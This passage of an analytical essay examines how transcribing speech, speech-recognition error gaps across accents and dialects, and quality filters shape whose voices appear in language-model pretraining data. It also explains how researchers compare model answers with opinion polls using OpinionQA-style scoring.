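Men seem to do most of the talking. Litterer and colleagues cite earlier research that found men overrepresented among the hosts of top shows. They also found the lowest average pitch in shows about science, leisure and technology, which may reflect a shortage of women. Better figures exist for news influencers, people who regularly discuss current events to a large following online. Pew Research Center examined 500 of them in 2024 and found that 63% were men and 30% were women. Business Insider compares this with a 2022 Pew survey of American journalists, in which 51% were men and 46% were women. Pew's researchers could not classify the influencers by race, ethnicity or age.

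Since women are about half of adults, their ratio is 0.6 among the influencers and 0.9 among the journalists. These are ratios of people, not words, but they suggest that adding influencers' videos to a corpus of news articles would lower women's share of it. Women were also scarce in the radio studios the MIT team studied. According to Nieman Lab, men were 68% of the influencers on YouTube but 50% of those on TikTok.

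EMARKETER's *More than 20% of US adults get news from influencers* reports that 27% of the influencers in the same study identified as Republican and 21% as Democrat, which leaves about half with no declared side. The right outnumbered the left by 39% to 13% on Facebook and 28% to 21% on YouTube, but trailed by 25% to 28% on TikTok, according to Engadget's *America’s ‘news influencers’ skew conservative, Pew report finds*. Transcripts of the most popular Facebook commentators would thus add about three conservatives for every liberal, although Pew Research Center found in 2025 that similar shares of Republicans (21%) and Democrats (22%) regularly get news from influencers.

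Many of these speakers also write. Nieman Lab reports that 85% of the influencers have an account on X. About a third host a podcast, according to NewsNation's *1 in 5 get news from social media influencers*. A podcast transcript may therefore repeat views that the host has already posted in writing. If the corpus already includes those posts, adding the transcript gives the host's views more weight without adding the views of people who only speak.

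A more serious objection is that most people publish nothing in any medium, so transcribing more speech cannot capture their views. Even if each of the 247,000 podcasts had two regular speakers, the collection would cover about half a million people, fewer than one in 500 American adults if all of them were American. In the example of groups A and B, both produce 100 million words. If B produces only 50 million, its ratio is 0.34 when the developer transcribes 5% of speech and only 0.67 when the developer transcribes all of it.

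A few prolific speakers can also make a group's ratio look adequate. One talkative retired couple with a daily show could supply as many words as thousands of their neighbours would, raising the ratio for retired people whether or not anyone else shared the couple's views. Reporting the number of distinct speakers from each group alongside the ratio would help, but that number is also unknown for most web data.

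### Where public life is mostly oral

The case for transcribing speech is strongest for groups that seldom write, because each hour of transcription raises their representation far more than that of groups that already write a fair amount. If group B writes 5% of its words instead of 30%, its ratio is 0.12 in a corpus without transcripts. Transcribing 5% of speech raises the ratio to 0.21, which is still very low but nearly double. In the original example, the same effort raised it only from 0.55 to 0.59.

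In several parts of the world, people tend to watch news rather than read it. According to the ABU's account of the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, audiences in India, Mexico and the Philippines lean towards video, while reading is more common in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) shows that 54% of respondents in Africa and 47% in Asia watch news on YouTube each week, compared with 24% in Europe. Podcasts are much easier to collect in bulk, but far fewer people use them for news. Across all 48 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 77% of people watch online news video every week and 11% listen to news podcasts.

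These surveys probably understate the difference, because people who struggle to read are unlikely to take part in them. The Reuters Institute polls people online and acknowledges that its samples slightly overrepresent online use, more so where fewer people have internet access. It describes its respondents in Nigeria and Kenya as more educated English speakers. Even so, when it asked in 2025 how AI might improve the news, Indian respondents' favourite idea was adapting articles to different reading levels, which also did well in other countries with lower literacy. If reading is an obstacle for people who answer questionnaires online, it is likely to be a bigger one for people who don't.

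A lot of speech is private and will remain unavailable for pretraining. In India, 58% of the institute's respondents get news on YouTube and 56% on WhatsApp, The News Minute reports. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 16% of Hispanic adults regularly get news on WhatsApp, against 1% of White adults. WhatsApp users can type or record their messages, and recording suits people who find writing difficult. Crawlers can't collect either kind of message, and few users would want them to. The figures don't separate voice messages from text, so nobody can use them to estimate how much opinion people exchange by voice. For groups that argue mainly in private chats, transcripts of public video can serve as a substitute, but they record different speakers.

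People who write can still be underrepresented because of their language. *SomaliWeb v1* is a corpus of about 303 million words in a language with some 25 million speakers, or about 12 words per speaker. Dutch has about as many speakers but many far larger corpora. None of the Somali text comes from audio. Its authors are unknown, so an auditor can't tell how much came from people in Somalia and how much from emigrants, foreign broadcasters or translators.

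Speech could change this quickly. At the English rate of 9,000 words an hour, the written corpus's 303 million words equal about 34,000 hours of talk. Four radio stations that talked around the clock would produce that much in under a year. It would take more stations in practice because they also play music, and the rate for Somali may differ. Very little Somali speech is available to developers so far. Khalid Yusuf Dahir, who created *SomaliWeb v1*, looked for Somali datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The audio he found included a speech recognition set of 68 hours, which at the same rate is about 600,000 words, or 0.2% of the size of the written corpus. Transcribing more would also depend on speech recognition that works well in Somali, and error rates tend to be higher in languages with little training data.

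Some languages are missing from large corpora entirely. Dahir compared three large multilingual web corpora and found Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya in all of them, but none included Afar, which about two million people speak in the same region. The ratio for Afar text is therefore zero in all three, and a developer can't raise it by giving Afar more weight. Somebody would first have to record and transcribe Afar speakers, or find Afar text that the crawlers missed. English translations of the recordings would be easier to fit into an existing corpus, but the model would then learn from the translator's words.

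## What transcription and quality filters remove

A developer who adds recordings of people underrepresented in a text-heavy corpus can still lose some of what they say. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and quality filters then remove some transcripts, depending on what each filter selects for. Researchers have measured these two losses mostly in separate studies, so the combined loss for any one group is still a guess.

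### Scoring a transcript by hand

A caller says "I do not want them to close the hospital", which is nine words. The software writes "I do want them to close a hospital". It has dropped "not" and replaced "the" with "a":

*word error rate = (1 wrong + 1 missing + 0 added) ÷ 9 spoken = 22%*

A second program writes "I do not want them to clothes the hospital now", with one wrong word and one added word, and also has a word error rate of 22%. Most readers could still work out the caller's opinion from this transcript, but the first program's transcript reverses it. Because word error rate gives every word equal weight, an auditor who cares about opinions should also read a sample of transcripts and check words like "not" and "never" and the names of people and parties.

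Mistakes of this kind hardly affect the representation ratio, which counts tokens, because a wrong word has about as many tokens as the right one. A group could have a ratio of 1 even if many of the sentences counted as its own contain words nobody said.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft (*This Wasn't Made for Me*, 2026), on more than 2,000 matched utterances. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the word error rate was about twice as high for speakers of African American English. The gap was just as large on identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it mainly to the component that interprets sound, not the one that predicts likely words.

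Software has improved a lot since then, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 utterances. In one of their datasets, Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same prompted sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. The most accurate model on these recordings, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers. If errors fell at random, about 75% of White speakers' ten-word sentences would come out perfectly, but only 41% of Black speakers'. (Real errors tend to cluster, so both figures are probably too low.)

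Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap (10.25% against 9.42%), which could be due to chance, but Qwen3-ASR still transcribed Black speakers more accurately. On these figures, a developer would choose Whisper for equal treatment, but Qwen3-ASR to get as many of Black speakers' words as possible transcribed correctly. Accuracy seems the better aim for pretraining data, because the developer can adjust the balance between groups afterwards but can't recover words that the software got wrong.

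Transcription systems also make more errors on some accents than on others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. Because these comparisons use the accent with the most errors in each set, the gap for a typical minority accent would be smaller.

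Newer systems were sometimes far worse than older ones. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS, a newer Meta model built to cover more languages, than with a version of Whisper. Metzger and colleagues think this happens because developers rarely test for it. Developers considered accent in only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their own reports.

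Mojarad and Tang looked for the causes of transcription errors in particular features of African American English. Using 10,036 utterances from recorded interviews with 223 speakers, they compared sentences without "is" or "are", such as "She happy", with sentences that had the verb, and words with a shortened ending, such as "tes'" for "test", with the full forms. The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the effects of these two features didn't consistently shrink. Mojarad and Tang also cite an earlier finding that software may transcribe "be comin'", which describes something that happens regularly, as "became", producing fluent English that misrepresents what the speaker meant.

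Metzger and colleagues cite older studies that found higher transcription error rates for elderly people and people from poorer backgrounds. These groups overlap with the audiences that prefer television to websites, so the extra errors would partly affect people who are already underrepresented in text. Within a broadcast, transcripts are probably less accurate for members of the public than for presenters, who usually have good microphones and often a standard accent. Consistent with this, the software used for the MIT radio collection gave lower confidence scores to callers' telephone speech than to hosts' speech.

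Most of these tests used people reading aloud. Conversation can be much harder to transcribe. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on recordings of nurses talking to patients at home. Amazon's general transcription service did best, with a median word error rate of 39%, while Whisper's was 84%. Error rates would be far lower for a studio podcast, but might not be for an oral history or a recorded town meeting.

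### Languages with little training data

For many languages, transcription software is nearly useless without further training. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, tested open models on 50 languages with very little recorded speech, including Khasi, Breton and Nigerian Fulfulde. The main measure was the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but counts characters instead of words. It suits a comparison across 11 writing systems that divide words differently.

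Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 50.3% as downloaded. Zolkepli then trained it on at most 1,000 clips per language, about 98 minutes of audio per language on average, and the rate fell to 13.5%. The 68-hour Somali speech set described earlier is about forty times that average.

The word error rate after training was still 41.5%, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. The best result from any model in the study was 34.4%. Zolkepli calls such output "a draft to correct, not a transcript". A developer who put it straight into a corpus would train the model on a misspelled form of the language. If the language has little written text, the misspellings could make up a large share of the model's training text in that language.

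Character error was 6.7 points higher for languages recorded from more people than for languages recorded from fewer. The extra training made the typical model 5.7 points worse at English, Spanish, French and German, so a developer would probably need to keep a separate model for the smaller languages.

### Invented text, lost tone and missing speakers

Speech recognition software sometimes produces sentences that nobody said. Whisper and many newer systems generate text one token at a time, as a language model does, and when the sound is unclear they can fill in plausible words. In an example from Ginjala and colleagues, an Indian-accented speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

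The largest version of Whisper added words that speakers hadn't said. These came to 9.62% of the words spoken by people with Indian accents, compared with 0.96% for American accents and 0.52% for Canadian ones. The added words made it less accurate on Indian accents than the smallest version tested (19.0% errors against 17.6%), although it was more accurate overall. Of its 495 added words, 43% came from loops in which the software repeated a phrase, 48% were small grammatical words, and about 9% (46 words) changed the meaning. All five models that attach a pretrained language model to the sound component had much lower rates of added words, below 3.1%.

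Pauses make the problem worse. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the clip, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Cutting long silences from recordings before transcription is therefore a sensible precaution.

Zolkepli gives two examples of Whisper's output before the extra training. For a clip of the Bible story of Jacob and Leah in Khasi, a language of north-east India, Whisper produced a Malay sentence thanking the viewer for watching. For a clip in Nigerian Fulfulde, it produced a few words and then repeated "mnayaj" for several lines. Corpus developers commonly filter out pages with many repeated words, so they would probably remove the second transcript, and the corpus would then contain nothing from that clip's speaker. The Malay sentence is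 short, but it is grammatical and could easily pass the filters as part of a longer text.

Transcription software can also remove the mixture of languages in a person's speech. Malay speakers often use English phrases, and when Zolkepli set Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the clips as Malay, it translated the English into Malay. The transcript may read well, but it no longer records how the person spoke.

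Even a perfect transcript omits how the speaker said the words. If a caller says "Great idea, close the only hospital for forty miles" in a bitter voice, listeners know that the caller opposes the closure. The transcript reads as support for it, even though its word error rate is 0%. A model might infer the sarcasm from the rest of the call. Writers are sarcastic too, but they know that readers can't hear them, so they often add a clue. The audits above measure only words, so they don't show how often a transcript reverses an opinion in this way.

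Transcripts may also fail to show who is speaking. Suppose a host says "So you'd shut it and save the money?" and the caller answers "No, never." Without names or line breaks, this looks like one person answering their own question. A host who reads out an opponent's argument before attacking it can appear to hold both views. Some software labels the speakers, but *Decoding disparities* found that it often assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong person when the talk was fast or people spoke over each other. Mainly for this reason, Amazon's service had an error rate of 86% on utterances of under five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. This matters because people often agree or disagree in short replies.

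It may not matter much for a base model which individual said something, since the model learns what text tends to follow what. But an auditor who wants to count the callers' words separately from the host's needs speaker labels that are mostly right, and so does a developer who wants to give the callers' words more weight.

### Training on the sound itself

Some developers now skip the transcript and train on the audio. Software converts the sound into a sequence of speech tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. Models trained only on speech tend to capture less knowledge and handle meaning less well, so developers often mix in text. One method is interleaving, in which a sentence starts as text, continues as speech tokens and may switch back.

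A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and only the last one produces the prediction. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied the final output step of such models to the earlier layers to see which token each layer would have predicted. In a model based on Meta's Llama 3.2, the first layers favoured speech tokens, most of the middle layers favoured text tokens, and the last few favoured speech tokens again. The written form of the spoken word was among the ten most likely tokens in at least one layer for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural recordings, even though nobody had trained the model to transcribe.

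The effect depended on how Sternberg and colleagues trained the model. The table shows how often the written word was among the ten most likely tokens for synthetic speech in versions they trained for comparison.

| Starting point | Training data | Written word found |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech and text, one third interleaved | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech and text, five sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
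| Text model | Speech and text, none interleaved | 3.8% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, one third interleaved | 2.2% |

Internal transcription is therefore common in one popular design but not inevitable. The models that transcribed more internally also tended to do better on simple factual tasks in speech, such as naming a capital city, so developers have a reason to prefer designs that encourage it.

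These results make it unlikely that raw audio solves the problem of accents. A model that converts speech into something like text still has to recognise the words, and Sternberg and colleagues saw such a model confuse similar sounds. They did not compare accents or dialects, but Ginjala and colleagues did so in transcription systems and concluded that fairness depended more on how the software compressed the sound than on the size of the attached language model. Interleaving also needs a transcript matched to the timing of the recording, so some speech recognition errors can enter the training data anyway.

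Whether the model retains tone is less clear. Sternberg and colleagues looked for words inside the model, which can hold other information at the same time. Training on audio gives a model the chance to learn that a bitter voice changes the meaning of "great idea", unless the conversion to speech tokens has already removed the bitterness. Researchers could test this by playing a model the same sentence in a sincere and a sarcastic voice and asking what the speaker thinks.

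### How filters change the share of transcripts

Filtering follows transcription, and it also applies to the many transcripts that people have already posted online. The most detailed figures come from WebOrganizer, the format classifier mentioned earlier. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built it in *Organize the Web* to sort web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats. They wrote a short definition of each category, used a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label sample pages, and revised the definitions where its labels were uncertain. They then trained the small classifier on a million labels from a smaller language model, followed by 80,000 from Llama 3.1 405B. The classifier uses a page's text and web address as input.

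On pages where the large model was confident, the small model assigned the same format 91.8% of the time overall and at least 80.5% for each format. These figures measure agreement between the two models, not agreement with people.

They then ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, which they had cleaned with simple rules and deduplicated. The "audio transcript" format made up 2.5%, or about 5 billion tokens. That is close to the size of the YouTube collection in the Common Pile, and the full web has many times more text than this sample.

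The category covers any written record of spoken language, including court hearings, films, podcasts, lectures, speeches and interviews in newspapers. Journalists have edited some of this speech, and screenwriters wrote some of it. Each page gets only one label, so the category leaves out quotations in ordinary news articles. Pages that merely describe a video go into a separate category for incomplete pages. The 2.5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of transcripts on the web, but a poor measure of how much everyday talk there is.

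Wettig and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value by imitating a larger model's ratings. Another, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. They also trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of formats and used the results to predict which mix would do best on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible way to continue a passage. The amounts of transcript below are calculated from the shares, and the scores are averages over nine tests for models with about a billion parameters.

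| How they chose the text | Transcripts (share) | Transcripts (billion tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.5% | 0.75 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.7% | 0.51 | 54.2 |
| DCLM filter | 5.1% | 1.53 | 55.1 |
| Formats tuned for MMLU | 0.2% | 0.06 | 52.2 |
| Formats tuned for HellaSwag | 1.2% | 0.36 | 52.7 |
| Formats tuned for both tests | 0.1% | 0.03 | 53.4 |

Every method beat random selection, so a developer could justify any of them by test scores. But the DCLM filter leaves three times as much transcript as FineWeb-Edu, though their scores differ by less than one point, and about fifty times as much as the mix tuned for both tests. A developer who switched from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM for that small difference in score would unintentionally triple the share of speech and might not notice.

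Whether a quality filter raises or lowers the share of conversational text depends on what it looks for. FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles and more than triples that of academic writing, but halves the share of comment sections. Most talk isn't meant to teach anything, so it scores badly. The DCLM filter increases the shares of transcripts, comment sections, question-and-answer forums and creative writing. Transcripts may do well because the filter's reference text is mostly conversation, but Wettig and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

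In the mix tuned for both tests, tutorials rise from 3.6% of the text to 20.3% and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%, which leaves less room for other formats. Transcripts fall to 0.1%, perhaps only because they help less with these questions than a textbook does, not because they do harm. None of the nine tests has questions about opinions, so dropping most of the speech doesn't lower the scores. The 0.1% figure is also uncertain, because it is a prediction from very small models, and Wettig and colleagues warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise.

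We can't tell from the total share of transcripts whose speech remains after filtering. Suppose 10,000 equally long pages include 250 transcripts, 200 of lectures and 50 of phone-in shows. A filter keeps 1,500 pages, including 72 of the lectures and three of the phone-ins. Transcripts' share of the text doubles from 2.5% to 5%, but the phone-ins' share falls from 0.5% to 0.2%.

The FineWeb-Edu filter raises the share of religious pages from 4.8% to 8.1%, and cuts sport from 7.3% to 1.5% and entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. If it treats transcripts the same way, sermons would make up a larger share of them and most sports talk would disappear, along with the political comment in sports podcasts. The published figures don't break transcripts down by topic, but Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus, so an auditor could count the transcripts on each topic.

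### Whose words the filters keep

Researchers studied whose writing passes quality filters before they had tools like WebOrganizer. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites, which show where they live and what they do. It found that some quality filters select largely by topic, so they remove more pages by people in certain occupations because of what those people write about.

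Wettig and colleagues later found much the same for FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on pages chosen at random, but in FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, still got 84% of the improvement in test scores. The figure for the DCLM filter was 35%, so that filter must depend more on differences between pages with the same topic and format.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to comparing speech with writing. The researchers used a classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American English, which they call African American Language. They found it in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu and between 0.007% and 0.18% in each of the other 11. They also found that C4's list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had marked as African American Language.

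However, the classifier is unreliable and probably overcounts texts in the variety. Three annotators who speak the variety found features of it in fewer than half of the texts they checked. About half of the texts with these features seemed unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were posts from companies imitating the style.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters. On web pages, 13 of them scored African American Language lower than the English typical of White Americans. But among sources of African American Language, 11 of the 16 scored transcripts of spoken interviews higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Slang and swearing may explain this, since people tend to use less of both in an interview. So filters don't necessarily disadvantage speech, and transcripts of African American Language might pass them more easily than much of the African American Language already online. However,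 Deas and colleagues point out that few such transcripts are available on the web.

The interviews came from the same archive that Mojarad and Tang used to test speech recognition. Deas and colleagues ran the filters on the archive's careful, ready-made transcripts. A developer would more likely transcribe the recordings with software, which makes more mistakes with these speakers, and the filters might score those transcripts lower. Running all 16 filters on both sets of transcripts would be easy and would measure the combined loss from transcription and filtering.

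Other filters remove toxic or sexual text, and they can remove mentions of some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* tested four of these filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. These rates would be much lower for ordinary web text, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

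These figures are about the people mentioned in a text, not its authors. The two groups overlap when people describe their own lives, as they often do in interviews and on phone-in shows.

Banned-word lists are also more likely to remove long recordings, because one listed word is enough to remove a whole document. If writers and speakers both used a listed word at random once in every 20,000 words, the chance of containing one would be 4% for a web page of 850 words, 17% for a 25-minute video with 3,800 words, and 26% for a podcast episode of 6,000 words. A single guest's remark would remove everything the others said. Developers can avoid most of this loss by splitting transcripts into shorter passages and applying the list to each one.

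## Measuring the opinions a model expresses

The lack of some people's speech in a corpus may or may not change the model's answers. An auditor can look for an effect by giving the model an opinion poll and comparing its answers with people's. Most tests of this kind follow OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew Research Center polls. Researchers were still using its data in late 2026, for example in *Necessary for What?* (2026).

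### Putting a poll to a model

The auditor first needs questions that people have already answered. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to privacy. Each poll recorded the answers and personal details of thousands of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues used this data to calculate the distribution of opinions among the American public and within 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people.

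The auditor then gives the model a question with its options labelled A, B, C and D, and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the letters get 6%, 12%, 18% and 24%, and all other tokens share the remaining 40%. The auditor ignores the other tokens and scales the four probabilities so that they total 100%, which gives an opinion distribution of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Santurkar and colleagues left out the option of refusing to answer and analysed it separately.

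Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) could not get usable ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so they asked it each question many times and counted how often it gave each answer.

In the default test, the prompt doesn't say who should be answering, and the auditor compares the model's single distribution of answers with that of every group. In a steering test, the prompt tells the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats, and the auditor compares the result with that group's answers. Because a steering test shows what the model can imitate on request, the default test is the better guide to which views the training favoured.

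### The similarity score

Most survey options have an order, so an answer of "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share of the answers times the number of steps it moves. Their score for one question is:

*score = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)*

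For options in order, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. In this example the question asks how much people trust their local hospital:

| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Not much | 30% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 20 |
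| Not at all | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 50 percentage points, a distance of 0.5. The largest possible distance is 3, when everybody has to move from one end of the scale to the other, so the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83. A survey's score is the average of its questions' scores.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula with a bracket in the wrong place. The printed version would give 0.17 here, and only 0.33 for a perfect match. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues report scores above 90%, so they evidently calculated them correctly.

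A score of 0.83 is lower than the 0.97 a model would get on this question by giving every option 25%. Scores therefore mean little until the auditor compares them with a baseline such as this one.

### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now old. Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models matched the public's opinions about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other's on climate change.

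The table gives some of the scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the tuned model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model was further from all of these groups than the base model was. The differences between groups are small. Davinci's scores for the lowest and highest income groups differ by 0.024, which on a four-option question equals moving 7% of the answers by one step.

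All nine models matched the opinions of some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, were over 65. That might help explain why the tuned models matched older people poorly, but the base models did too, and they were trained without such ratings.

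Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer the models by telling them to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. This helped only a little. Most of the models moved closer to the groups' opinions, but the gaps between well-matched and poorly matched groups remained. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), the test included no age groups, so it can't show whether steering would have helped the models match people over 65.

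GlobalOpinionQA extends the method to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They scored the similarity between the model's distribution of answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

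Telling the model to answer like a Russian brought its answers closest to those of Russians, which asking the questions in Russian did not do. But the instruction also produced stereotypes. It raised the probability of the model calling sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer.

### Base models and assistants

Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two may differ in other ways. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three recent base models with post-trained versions of the same models, on 59 of Pew's questions about economics. They asked in two ways. In one, the model answered in its own words as a person in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's options. In the other, the model estimated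 what percentage of people would choose each option. These are their average distances, converted to OpinionQA's score:

| Model | Interview, base | Interview, post-trained | Estimate, base | Estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Giving every option the same share would score 0.81, so the post-trained models did no better than chance at answering as people. Base models did better in every case. They also showed fairly accurately which groups disagree with which, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled those differences. The poll dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may come from people changing their minds.

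Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 at estimating public opinion, the best result in the study. This task tests factual knowledge, so a model could estimate exactly what older Americans think about pensions and still write about pensions as a young graduate would.

An auditor who wants to trace a model's opinions back to its pretraining corpus should test the base model if possible. Leading developers don't release their base models, so tests of the most capable models measure the combined effects of pretraining and post-training.

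The most recent assistants still do badly in steering tests. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and had them answer eight policy questions as each person. The shares choosing each position differed from those in national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons of which of two groups favoured a position more, GPT-6 Sol's answers matched those of real Koreans in 49 and showed the reverse in 51. Among its characters aged 60 and over, 32% put stronger penalties before voluntary efforts to protect the environment, compared with 53% of real Koreans that age.

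### Option order and random answers

The best-known criticism of OpinionQA's method is that models may respond to the letters labelling the options instead of the content of the options. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to whichever of two answers is labelled A. It will seem to favour keeping a hospital open when that is option A, and closing it when the auditor swaps the options. Averaged over both orders, each answer gets 50%, which shows no preference.

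In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this kind of bias in all 43 models they tested. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as health insurance, and shuffled the answer options. When they averaged the results over the different orders, base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

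Near-random answers can make a model seem to favour certain groups. Suppose younger people's answers to a question are split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and older people's are split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A model that picks at random scores 0.97 for similarity to the young and 0.70 for similarity to the old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated their analysis on the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and the widowed had the least evenly spread of any marital status. Low earners and moderates, whom base models match well, had the most evenly spread answers in their categories.

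Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options, and report that their results held. This addresses the complaint about letters but not the one about random answers, because a model that answers at random splits its answers equally whatever the order. Grief-Albert and colleagues provide a better reply, since their interviews had no options to choose from. Their base models came closer to people's answers than an equal split did in 20 of 21 comparisons using the Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 using a measure that ignores the order of the options. Recent base models therefore seem to express something about public opinion, but not much.

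Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. They found no bias towards particular answer letters, because the models' ratings followed people's. However, they kept the options in one order, and A was the most common answer among both people and models, so shuffling the options would have been a more convincing check. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove such bias.

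A simple precaution is to also calculate the score that random answers would get for each group, and report how much better the model does. In the example above, a model that scored 0.80 for older people would be doing better than chance, while one that scored 0.90 for younger people would be doing worse than chance.

### Forced choices and wording

A multiple-choice test makes the model pick an option, even if it would never take sides in an ordinary conversation. Developers train assistants to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, but the tuned models in OpinionQA refused as little as 1–2% of the time. Durmus and colleagues print one answer in which the model picks "Depends on the situation" and then adds that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. Measuring only the probability of the option's letter misses that disclaimer.

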